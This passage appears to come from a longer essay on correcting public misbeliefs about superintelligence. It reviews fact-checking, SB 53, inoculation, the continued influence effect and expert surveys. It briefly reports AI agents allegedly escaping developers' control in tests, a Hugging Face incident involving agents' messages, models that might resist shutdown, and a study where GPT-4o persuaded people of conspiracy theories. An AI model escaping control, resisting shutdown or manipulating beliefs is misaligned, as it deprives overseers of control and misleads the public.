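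*The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (2014) provides better evidence. It reports a randomised experiment in which the political scientists Nyhan and Reifler divided 1,169 state legislators in nine American states into three groups during the 2012 election campaign. They sent the first group three letters pointing out that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact operated in their state and that a bad rating could damage their careers. Each letter included two examples of PolitiFact's harshest verdict, "pants on fire". According to Poynter (2013), the letters said that lying puts a politician's career at risk "but only when those lies are exposed". The second group received letters that mentioned only a study of politicians' accuracy, in case knowing that someone was watching was enough to change their behaviour. The third group received nothing.

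By election day, PolitiFact or a news article had questioned the accuracy of 5 legislators who were sent the threatening letters (1.3 per cent) and 22 of the others (2.8 per cent). If the letters had made no difference, we would expect about 11 in the first group, so the estimated effect is a difference of roughly six politicians. Nyhan and Reifler used a one-sided test, which can only detect an effect in the direction they predicted, and got a p-value of 0.028. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

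Baum reports that the letters made legislators less likely to make false statements, but the experiment did not measure this. Nyhan and Reifler counted public criticism, which legislators could have avoided by making vaguer claims that are harder to check. The legislators who received letters don't seem to have just spoken less, since they got about as much news coverage as the others.

Public criticism is more likely to deter a state legislator facing re-election than a famous professor or a billionaire. Baum warns that professional contrarians may enjoy it, and that attacking people who might build superintelligence could make them less willing to listen to safety advice. Critics should target only clearly false claims, like Pinker's about AGI projects, because punishing people for taking a side on an open question would give experts a good reason to keep their opinions to themselves.

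### Pressure from customers and employees

Companies need a good reputation with customers, investors, regulators and staff. Baum therefore suggests creating a demand for accurate statements about superintelligence, and he sees some good even in greenwashing. An oil company that boasts about the solar panels on its headquarters deserves less credit than it wants, but people may still learn from its advertisement that humans are warming the planet. An AI company could similarly exaggerate its virtue while describing superintelligence accurately.

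This depends on whether customers can recognise an accurate statement, which is much harder for superintelligence than for solar panels. If they can't, companies will learn to say whatever sounds responsible.

Baum thought employees were more promising. In 2018 Google's staff protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military, and Google decided not to renew the contract. This shows that employees can make a company give up profitable work. The protest wasn't about false statements, though, and employees who own shares in an AI company have a financial reason not to contradict it.

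### Steering journalists towards real disputes

Journalists often quote both sides of a dispute to be fair. When the evidence has settled the question, this is false balance, because it makes the losing side look much stronger than it is. In *Balance as Bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) found that just over half of a sample of articles from four leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes of global warming.

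Baum's remedy is to give journalists a better dispute to write about, such as how far governments should regulate superintelligence or which values its designers should give it. Journalists would still have two sides and some drama to report, but they could treat it as a fact that people are trying to build superintelligence.

Some evidence suggests that journalists respond to this sort of encouragement. *Why do journalists fact-check?* (Graves, Nyhan and Reifler, 2016) describes a field experiment in which American reporters fact-checked more after receiving messages about the practice's high status and its place in the values of journalism. Messages about audience demand were somewhat less effective. People who want better coverage of superintelligence might therefore do well to appeal to reporters' professional pride, although fact-checking a politician is quite different from choosing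 which dispute to cover.

False balance is also less of a danger here than with global warming. If a journalist asks two informed experts when superintelligence will arrive and their answers differ by thirty years, printing both is accurate.

### Legal duties

Baum thought laws against false statements were unlikely to help much. He cited the American government's case against the tobacco companies for deceiving the public about cancer, which began in 1999 and lasted until an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2009. He argued that AI changes too quickly for such a long case, and that nobody can prove much about a machine that doesn't exist yet. He added that superintelligence might make current legal systems irrelevant.

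California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, added by a 2025 bill called SB 53, prohibits companies that develop the most powerful AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how the companies manage it. Large developers must also publish a safety plan and tell the truth about whether they follow it.

Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53* reports that the law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model escaping its developer's control, so the law covers some of the dangers people associate with superintelligence.

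The rule has some large gaps. It does not apply to statements a company made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, which protects most honest forecasts and probably some careless ones. A California State Assembly analysis lists this exemption among the late changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Investors may soon value Anthropic at $1 trillion, a million times that maximum. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. The rule also doesn't cover politicians, journalists, lobby groups or professors.

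One response to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, was that the rule encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. That worry is reasonable for interviews and blog posts, but the law also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, so they can't stay completely silent.

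In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its statements about safety, but it relied on older laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, and that no court has yet ruled on them. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*.

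Baum seems to have been right about forecasts, since a court can't decide whether superintelligence will arrive by 2030, but too pessimistic about other claims. A court can decide, for example, whether a company monitored its tests as it said it did. The state also sued only four months after the Hugging Face attack, although a final ruling could take years.

Securities law, which Baum's paper did not discuss, may already have produced more public disclosure. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must tell investors about significant risks to its business. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages are about risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*,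 Anthropic's listed risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that might "resist shutdown".

Anthropic's S-1 is a poor measure of how dangerous the company thinks AI is. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding one. Their duty is also to investors, so the filing describes even disasters by their effect on the business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger quite a lot.

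Other people can still use these disclosures. On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic's amended prospectus, filed two days earlier, that a catastrophic AI incident might be too costly for the whole insurance industry to cover. The groups argue that the companies' warnings are true and that courts should therefore stop the companies. If suits like this succeed, companies may become more reluctant to give warnings that no law requires.

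### How inoculation works

All these strategies are aimed at the people and companies that spread claims. Inoculation, also called prebunking, prepares the audience instead. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines, which expose the body to a weakened germ so that it can fight the real one. A full inoculation message has three steps:

1. It warns people that someone may try to mislead them, so that they pay attention.
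2. It shows them a weakened version of the false claim, too brief or too obviously flawed to persuade them.
3. It explains why the claim is wrong, which gives them an argument to remember when they meet the full version.

Van der Linden and colleagues (2017) tested this on 2,167 Americans in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*. The false claim came from a real petition, supposedly signed by 31,000 scientists, which denied that humans were causing dangerous warming. Before and after reading the messages, participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing climate change.

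Reading that 97 per cent of climate scientists agreed raised the average estimate by about 20 percentage points, while reading about the petition alone lowered it by 9. When people read both, the effects almost cancelled out. Some people were given a general warning, before they saw the petition, that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics, and their estimates rose by 6.5 points. Others received the warning and a detailed refutation, which mentioned that the signatories included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls. Their estimates rose by nearly 13 points, so the full inoculation preserved about two-thirds of the original gain.

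The conditions were very favourable because people saw the false claim minutes after reading a refutation of that exact claim. Outside an experiment, nobody knows which claim will spread next.

In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five short videos about manipulative techniques, such as scapegoating and false dichotomies (pretending there are only two options). The one about false dichotomies used a scene from *Star Wars*. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 participants, people who had watched a video were better at recognising its technique than people who had watched an unrelated one.

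The researchers then showed two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, at a cost of about five cents a view. Within a day, they asked some viewers and a control group to identify the technique in one made-up headline. About 22,600 people answered, and the videos improved recognition by around 5 per cent on average. The effect was small, but the method is cheap and worked on people who were just using YouTube as usual. Recognising that a headline is manipulative is easier than knowing whether it is false. Someone can use emotional language to say something true, and many false claims about superintelligence are made in calm, polite language.

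The effects fade over time. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens et al., 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants. Texts and videos could still have an effect after a month, while the effects of games wore off faster. Reminders of the message made the protection last longer. A single campaign in September 2026 would therefore probably have left people with little protection by December.

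### Whether people only learn to doubt

Inoculation may just make people suspicious. Someone who learns to call every claim false will reject all the true ones along with the false ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study tasks like spotting a blip on a radar screen, separates these two effects. A hit is calling a false claim false, and a false alarm is calling a true claim false. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", measures discernment:

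d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If people call true claims false as often as they call false claims false, d′ is 0 and they can't tell the two apart.

A second number, c, measures the general tendency to say "false":

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

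A lower c means people are more inclined to call any claim false. The table uses invented numbers to show two possible results of training for someone who judges 100 false claims and 100 true ones.

| Invented example | False claims called false | True claims called false | Total mistakes | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 30 | 70 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| After course A | 80 | 53 | 73 | 0.77 | −0.46 |
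| After course B | 72 | 20 | 48 | 1.42 | 0.13 |

Before training, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.30) is −0.524, so d′ is 0.253 + 0.524, or about 0.78. Course A has made people more suspicious but no more discerning, and they now make slightly more mistakes than before. Course B has roughly doubled their discernment and left their general suspicion almost unchanged. Course A looks better than course B only if we just count how many false claims people catch.

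Some real training resembles course A. In *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of two inoculation games, one of which has players build a fake-news empire. When the true and false headlines were comparable, players became more likely to call both kinds false but no better at telling them apart.

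Later evidence is more encouraging. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon et al., 2025) combined 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants and found that inoculation improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general. Two of its authors, van der Linden and Lewandowsky, had helped develop some of the training, so an independent replication would be valuable. Still, the objection seems to apply to some games and tests, not to inoculation as a whole.

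Too much suspicion would be especially harmful with superintelligence because some strange reports are true, such as the one about the Hugging Face agents' messages. Researchers also can't calculate d′ for open questions because they don't know which answers to count as hits.

### An inoculation message about test scores

There don't seem to be any published trials of inoculation against false beliefs about superintelligence. A message against the belief that superintelligence already exists might read:

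> You may soon see a post claiming that superintelligence has arrived because an AI model beat people on a difficult test. The score may well be real, but superintelligence means being far better than people at nearly everything, and one test covers only a small part of that. A pocket calculator beats everyone at long division without being superintelligent. Finding out what the test measured can help you judge such a claim.

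The first sentence contains the warning and the weakened claim, and the rest is the refutation. The message leaves open whether anyone will ever build superintelligence and whether it would be dangerous. It also says that the score may be real, so that people don't start rejecting accurate reports of progress.

Researchers would need to test the message on both true and false claims, then repeat the test a month later. One of the true claims could be about GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3. If people who had read the message were more likely to call that claim false than people who hadn't, researchers would need to rewrite the message.

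## Correcting a false belief once it is held

Telling people the truth often isn't enough to correct a false belief. Someone can accept that a claim is false, remember the correction, and still use the claim when thinking about something else. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

### The warehouse fire

The classic experiment on this effect is about a warehouse fire. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow devised it in 1988, and *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992) reports a version with 64 students at the University of Michigan. The students read 13 short messages about the investigation. In the fifth, they read that a storage closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Some read in the next message that this was a mistake and the closet had been empty. Others read the correction near the end. A control group instead read from the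 start that the closet was empty.

The students then answered ten questions that required some inference, such as why the fire had been so intense and why an insurer might refuse to pay. Over 90 per cent of those who had read the correction remembered it, but on average 3.5 to 4 of their answers fitted the story of carelessly stored paint and gas, compared with 1.3 in the control group. An immediate correction worked no better than a late one. Students corrected immediately had almost no time to draw conclusions beforehand, which suggests that the effect wasn't just a failure to revise earlier conclusions.

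Baum makes the effect sound more blatant than it was by describing people in these experiments as acknowledging that the chemicals were absent and then citing them as the cause of the fire. When Johnson and Seifert asked 61 students in a later experiment what was responsible for the fire, only eight named the paint and gas, and some of the 61 had never received a correction. Students mentioned the false detail much more often when the questions were indirect.

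The original estimate of the effect was probably also too large. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. People who had read the false detail still relied on it more than the control group did, but the difference was less than half that in a 1994 version (0.69 standard deviations instead of 1.52). With so few participants, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29. Researchers have found the effect many times with other stories, so it is very likely real, but corrections may not always fail as badly as they did in the first experiments.

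### Why the false claim survives

One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap. People who read about a fire build a mental model in which each event has a cause. If a correction removes the cause and puts nothing in its place, the explosions and toxic smoke no longer make sense, so people go back to blaming the paint and gas.

In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) tested this by giving some students another cause. After learning that the closet was empty, these students read that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances.

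| What the students read | Average number of answers that fitted the paint and gas |
|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, with no correction | 4.32 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 |
| Signs of arson, with no mention of paint and gas | 2.10 |

The plain correction made almost no difference. The correction with an alternative cause removed most of the effect, but these students still referred directly to the paint and gas about three times each. In another experiment, Johnson and Seifert placed the same materials in a shop across the street from the fire. Most students remembered them but rarely used them to explain anything. So people seem to hold on to a false claim much more because it explains something than because they have heard it.

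The other main explanation is that people fail to retrieve the correction. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction*, explain that new information doesn't erase old information. Both stay in memory and compete. On one version of this account, a correction attaches a "false" tag to the claim. People are more likely to remember the claim without the tag when the claim feels familiar and they don't try to recall where they heard it. In support of this, a corrected claim continues to influence people more strongly when they have heard it repeatedly, when more time has passed, and when they are older.

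Both explanations are probably partly right, but failed retrieval can't easily explain the arson result. Students who got the alternative cause relied less on the false detail than those who got the plain correction, even though fewer of them remembered the correction (75 per cent compared with 95 per cent).

Denying the false story about Facebook's chatbots and their secret language leaves the same sort of gap. If we only say that Facebook didn't panic, people will wonder why it changed the chatbots, so a correction should also give the real reason.

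### What happened to the backfire effect

In 2018 Baum advised people to avoid messages of the form "X is false", especially when the audience is barely paying attention. He worried about the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to remove. He reasoned that hearing "X is false" makes X more familiar, and that people need mental effort to remember the "false" part. Studies had found the problem to be worst among the elderly. Although many of the prominent people in the superintelligence debate were busy, he took some comfort that few were elderly.

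This was a common view at the time. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook*, a popular guide first published in 2011, had warned communicators that debunking a myth can reinforce it. Political scientists had also reported a second kind of backfire, in which people believe something more strongly because the correction threatens their politics or values.

Later researchers looked for both kinds of backfire effect and mostly didn't find them. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people. They chose polarised issues, where backfire seemed most likely, and found no correction that reliably caused it. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, reviewed the evidence and argued that poor measurement could explain some of the earlier findings. For example, people often answer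 the same question slightly differently on different days. If researchers ask only one question and have no control group, some of this random movement will look like backfire.

*The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2020) revised the handbook's earlier advice, concluding that corrections backfire only occasionally, that nobody can reliably predict when, and that fear of backfire is no reason to avoid correcting people. Repeating a myth while refuting it usually does no harm, even to people who had never heard the myth. The handbook also reports that the only study to test directly whether too many counterarguments can backfire found that a larger number of relevant arguments generally worked better. Ecker and colleagues are slightly more cautious about corrections that threaten someone's worldview, but they too see growing agreement that even these usually help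 a little.

So Baum's reason for avoiding "X is false" was mostly wrong, but the advice is still fairly good. A bare denial is weak because it offers nothing to replace the false belief, as with the students who read only that the closet was empty. Repeating a myth more than necessary is also unwise, because people are more likely to believe what they have heard many times. But someone who has time for only a short denial shouldn't keep quiet for fear of making things worse.

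Some false claims aren't worth correcting. Lewandowsky and colleagues give the example of a myth that earwax can dissolve concrete, which doesn't need refuting if nobody has heard of it. An obscure post claiming that a chatbot has secretly become superintelligent probably isn't worth correcting either, until it starts to spread.

### Detailed refutation

A detailed refutation explains what is wrong, why it is wrong and what is true instead. Baum recommended it too, citing a meta-analysis that found it the most effective way to correct students' misconceptions about science. Its main drawback is that it takes time to read, so Baum thought it would work better with experts and students than with people watching a short television interview.

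Lewandowsky and colleagues recommend this order:

1. State the fact, if it is possible to do so simply and memorably.
2. Warn people that a myth is coming, then mention it once.
3. Explain how the myth misleads, including why people believed it.
4. State the fact again, so that it is the last thing people read.

Their example is the argument that global warming must be natural because the climate has changed naturally before. The mistake is to assume that something with one possible cause can't have another. They compare it to finding a murder victim and concluding that the person died of natural causes because other people have.

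The content of a refutation seems to matter more than whether it starts with the myth or the facts. The handbook itself suggests starting with the myth when the facts are too complicated to sum up briefly, and Ecker and colleagues mention an early study in which that order worked at least as well as starting with the facts. This is useful for correcting beliefs about superintelligence, because the truth is often something like "experts disagree, for these reasons", which doesn't make a memorable opening line.

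Some experiments suggest that whether people accept a correction depends more on their trust in the source than on its perceived expertise, although expertise may matter more for scientific subjects. This is a problem for AI companies, whose researchers know a great deal about the technology but have an obvious interest in what the public believes about it. An independent computer scientist might persuade more people despite knowing less about the newest models.

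The benefits of even a good refutation wear off. Ecker and colleagues report that they can last several weeks but sometimes disappear sooner, so people may have to repeat the correction. A refutation also may not change what people do, because someone who stops believing a false claim about AI may still support the same policies for other reasons.

### Conversations with an AI

A chatbot can ask someone why they believe something, while the writer of a refutation has to guess. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. The participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 and then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The researchers told the model to argue against the theory, except in a control group,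 where it talked about something else.

The conversations reduced belief by about 20 per cent on average, so someone who began at 80 would fall to about 64. About a quarter of people fell below the midpoint of the scale, but most still leaned towards the theory. The reduction was just as large two months later, whereas other corrections fade quickly. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 of them true, one misleading and none false.

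In a follow-up, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether people were persuaded because they were talking to a machine, which they might see as neutral. All 955 participants talked to an AI, but some were told it was a human expert. Belief fell by similar amounts either way. The arguments themselves seem to persuade people, so a patient human who knew as much could presumably do the same, though very few people know that much about every conspiracy theory.

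The most worrying result comes from *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), in which Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against theories that people were unsure about. The model raised belief when arguing for a theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against one. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to promote the theories, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief. These conversations can therefore move people towards whatever view the person writing the instructions chooses, true or false, unless that person also insists on accuracy. All three studies share some of the same researchers, so replications by unconnected teams would be valuable.

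Using AI to correct beliefs about AI raises extra problems. A chatbot made by OpenAI is not a neutral source on whether OpenAI is reckless or its products are dangerous. Someone who believes that AI systems deceive people also has good reason not to trust a chatbot on the question. A model's information can be months out of date, which is a bigger problem for claims about AI than for claims about the moon landings, because AI is changing quickly.

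A chatbot's apparent intelligence could also change people's beliefs, whatever it argues. If it argues brilliantly that superintelligence doesn't exist yet, some people may conclude that it does. To separate this effect from that of the argument, an experiment would need a comparison group who had an equally impressive conversation about another subject.

The safest approach would be to use chatbots only for claims that people can check elsewhere, such as what a benchmark measured or whether a company has a superintelligence team, and to publish the chatbot's instructions. A chatbot that persuades millions of people to take one side of an open question isn't correcting a false belief.

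### Motivated reasoning

People judge new information against what they already believe, and they tend to be more critical of information they would rather not accept. This is called motivated reasoning. Baum suggests several ways it could affect beliefs about superintelligence.

Superintelligence threatens most people's view of technology as a tool that humans control. It may also threaten their self-worth, since it is hard to feel capable and useful if a computer will soon be better at everything. AI researchers have had a further reason to resist the idea: they fear an "AI winter", in which funding for their field collapses. The computer scientist Peter Bentley warned that large claims about AI could bring on another one.

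Other people have reasons to want superintelligence to be real. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has written that since he was about 15, his main goal has been to build an AI smarter than himself and then retire. Some people are attached to the idea of a magnificent future, and others have spent their careers trying to prevent a catastrophe. If superintelligence turned out to be impossible, they would have to accept that much of their work was about something that would never happen.

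These are reasonable guesses, but Baum acknowledges that we can only infer people's motives from what they write. It is also far too easy to accuse someone of motivated reasoning, because everyone in the debate has some motive. Looking for it in our own thinking is more useful.

One of the motives, the fear of losing funding, has also partly reversed since 2018. Baum suggested offering grants and conference slots to make superintelligence a more respectable subject, if it was correct to take it seriously. By 2026, companies that promised AGI or superintelligence were raising enormous sums, so many researchers had a financial reason to believe in it. Rewarding people for holding either view on an open question is a bad idea, because it makes their opinions less informative to everyone else.

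Many false beliefs about AI probably arise without a motive. Ecker and colleagues describe research in which people answered trick questions, such as what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place (the answer is second). Those who answered correctly were also better at telling true headlines from false ones, whether or not the headlines suited their politics. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database most likely hasn't thought about it much, and an explanation may be all they need.

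### Affirming people's values first

To counter motivated reasoning, Baum recommends affirming what people care about before telling them something unwelcome. A speaker might tell AI researchers that their work is impressive and important, then explain why superintelligence is worth considering. Someone addressing people who fear a catastrophe could agree that preventing catastrophes matters, then explain why this one may be less likely than they think.

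The idea comes from experiments on self-affirmation, in which people write briefly about their own values or strengths. This is supposed to make them feel secure enough to consider threatening facts. In Baum's version, a speaker does the affirming and the audience only listens. Even if the writing exercise works, a compliment from a stranger might not, and people may notice that it is meant to win them over.

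The evidence for the self-affirmation exercise has become weaker since he wrote. Ecker and colleagues called it mixed and made no firm recommendation. In *The Roles of Information Deficits and Identity Threat in the Prevalence of Misperceptions* (2019), Nyhan and Reifler found that showing people the facts in a graph reduced false beliefs, but self-affirmation didn't consistently make them more willing to accept uncomfortable facts. The most discouraging evidence comes from *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (2022), in which Lyons and colleagues combined studies by several separate research teams. The teams used different exercises and measured different outcomes, including factual beliefs and belief in conspiracy theories, and consistently found little effect.

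Most of these studies were about politics, so self-affirmation could still work better when the threat is to someone's sense of being useful, which is closer to what it was designed for. But nobody should rely on it. Being polite and acknowledging what someone has got right are worthwhile anyway, since people who feel insulted may stop listening. A communicator with limited time should spend most of it on a clear explanation.

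### A worked correction

Consider the false belief that nobody is really trying to build superintelligence. A long correction might read:

> Some of the world's largest technology companies are trying to build superintelligence, which means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Microsoft set up a team for this in November 2025, and Meta renamed its AI research arm to stress the same goal. The claim that nobody is really working on it is wrong, but it's easy to see why people believe it. Superintelligence doesn't exist, and most of the AI we use was made for ordinary jobs like writing emails. In 2018 a famous psychologist wrote that he knew of no projects to build AI with human-level general ability. But people often try to build things that don't exist yet, whether or not they succeed. They tried to fly for centuries before they managed it, and they tried to turn lead into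 gold by alchemy and never did. These companies have said publicly that they are trying to build superintelligence and have hired people to do it, though they may fail, and experts disagree about whether success would be good for us.

This follows the handbook's order. The second paragraph mentions the myth once and explains why it seemed plausible, so that readers aren't left wondering how a famous psychologist could have got it wrong. It uses two comparisons because either would be misleading alone, flight by suggesting that the companies will succeed and alchemy by suggesting that they won't.

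The one-sentence version might be:

> Nobody has built superintelligence, but it isn't true that nobody is trying, because Microsoft and Meta both have teams working on it.

The short version of the correction begins with the part of the belief that is true, which makes the correction easier to accept. It avoids the wording "nobody has built superintelligence yet" because "yet" implies that someone will. It is too short to explain where the myth came from, so its effect will probably fade sooner than that of the long version, but it fits in a social media post or an interview.

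A good test of either version would ask directly whether anyone is trying to build superintelligence, and would also include indirect questions. People might answer the direct question correctly, like the students who remembered that the closet was empty, but a few minutes later dismiss a proposed law on superintelligence because they think there is nobody for it to regulate.

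## Telling the public what experts think

Few people can check the arguments about superintelligence themselves, so it makes sense for them to ask what experts believe. Communicators can therefore use a consensus message, which tells people what share of experts agree on a claim, to correct a false belief. Most of the evidence on these messages comes from climate change, where nearly all experts agree. AI researchers disagree about most of the big questions, so an honest message about their views has to report that disagreement.

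### The gateway belief model

The psychologist Sander van der Linden, who ran the inoculation experiment about the climate petition, developed the gateway belief model with several colleagues. It has four steps:

1. Someone hears that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming.
2. Their own estimate of how many scientists agree goes up.
3. They become more convinced that humans are causing global warming, and more worried about it.
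4. They may then become more willing to support policies against it.

The estimate in step 2 is the gateway. A message can raise it only if people's initial estimate is too low. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* explains that many people, especially in the United States, underestimate how much climate scientists agree.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 10,527 people. Reading the 97 per cent message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, so the average reader gave a higher estimate than about 68 per cent of the people who hadn't read it. The effects on the model's later steps were much smaller. Belief in climate change rose by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, depending on the question. Worry rose by 0.05, which could be due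 to chance, and support for public action did not measurably change. A second message, which added that scientists consider climate change a crisis, worked no better.

Researchers had already been arguing about that last step. The legal scholar Dan Kahan reanalysed an early American test and argued that the message had not made people noticeably more supportive of climate policy. Defenders of the model reply that the effect is indirect. People who think scientists agree are more likely to believe in climate change, and people who believe in it are more likely to support action, so each step should pass on part of the effect. But the evidence for these links is partly correlational, and someone who already wants climate action may assume that scientists agree with her.

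Even if every link is causal, the message would have only a small effect on policy support. Suppose that raising someone's estimate of the consensus by one standard deviation strengthens their belief by 0.2, and that strengthening their belief by one standard deviation raises their support for policy by 0.3. (These two numbers are invented.) The message would then raise support by 0.47 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 0.03 standard deviations. The margins of error in the 27-country study were about 0.05, so an effect that small would probably have been too small for the study to detect. One message may therefore raise policy support slightly, but it is very unlikely to change how anyone votes.

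The model should also work in reverse. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, some participants read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agreed and others read that only 63 per cent did. Participants' beliefs moved with their estimates of the consensus. Telling people that AI experts are divided could therefore make them doubt the whole subject, even if the experts agree on parts of it.

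### Who counts as an expert

Superintelligence has no equivalent of climate science, an established field whose members study the question the public is asking. One contributor to the forum discussion *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* called technical AI researchers perhaps the best choice of expert but still not a good one, because their job is to make progress on particular problems, not to forecast how all that progress will affect the world.

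The other groups that could count as experts have different weaknesses. Employees of the leading companies have seen the newest models, but many own shares in those companies. Safety researchers know the arguments about catastrophe best, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Professional forecasters have track records, but mostly on questions whose answers were known within a few years.

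*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), by Severin Field, reports a survey of 111 AI experts that asked what they knew about safety research. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. The experts least familiar with safety ideas were the least concerned.

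Field thinks this lack of familiarity influences how people judge the risk. It may, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, and someone can understand an argument without knowing its name. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that a brilliant engineer has considered the case for catastrophe and rejected it. People who study the subject don't necessarily agree either. Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts it at effectively zero.

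### The largest survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, long before the 2026 warnings and the Hugging Face attack. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues, and about 10 per cent replied.

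The most quoted question is how likely progress in AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent. The mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. For example, if five people answered 1, 4, 10, 20 and 55 per cent, their median would be 10 and their mean 18.

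In 2023 the median was 5 per cent, so it had doubled to 10 per cent in about a year. The doubling overstates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a small shift can move the median from one to the next. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51 per cent of researchers answered at least 10 per cent. If a few more in every hundred had answered below 10 per cent, the median would have been below 10 too. The mean had risen only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

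The spread is more informative than either average. About half the researchers gave less than 10 per cent, a quarter gave between 10 and 25, and a quarter gave 25 or more. Answers in the 2023 survey ran from 0 to 100 per cent, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. He put the same question to 241 AI models. Their answers don't amount to a second opinion because, as he points out, the models are probably repeating what they learned in training, including published surveys of experts.

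Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level depend heavily on how the question is asked. The researchers' combined answer was 2042 for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for an even chance that every occupation could be automated. The two questions sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers are 56 years apart. A campaigner could therefore mislead people while quoting either year accurately.

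### Whether the worried were more likely to answer

A survey with a 10 per cent response rate is open to response bias, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the previous round's survey. The error could be large. If only 30 per cent of the people who ignored the latest survey would have given a risk of at least 10 per cent, the figure for everyone invited would be about 32 per cent instead of 51.

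Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk, and about 95 per cent of the people who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Her most convincing point is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 per cent, the same as everyone else. The result therefore can't be due to an excess of respondents who were already worried about AI.

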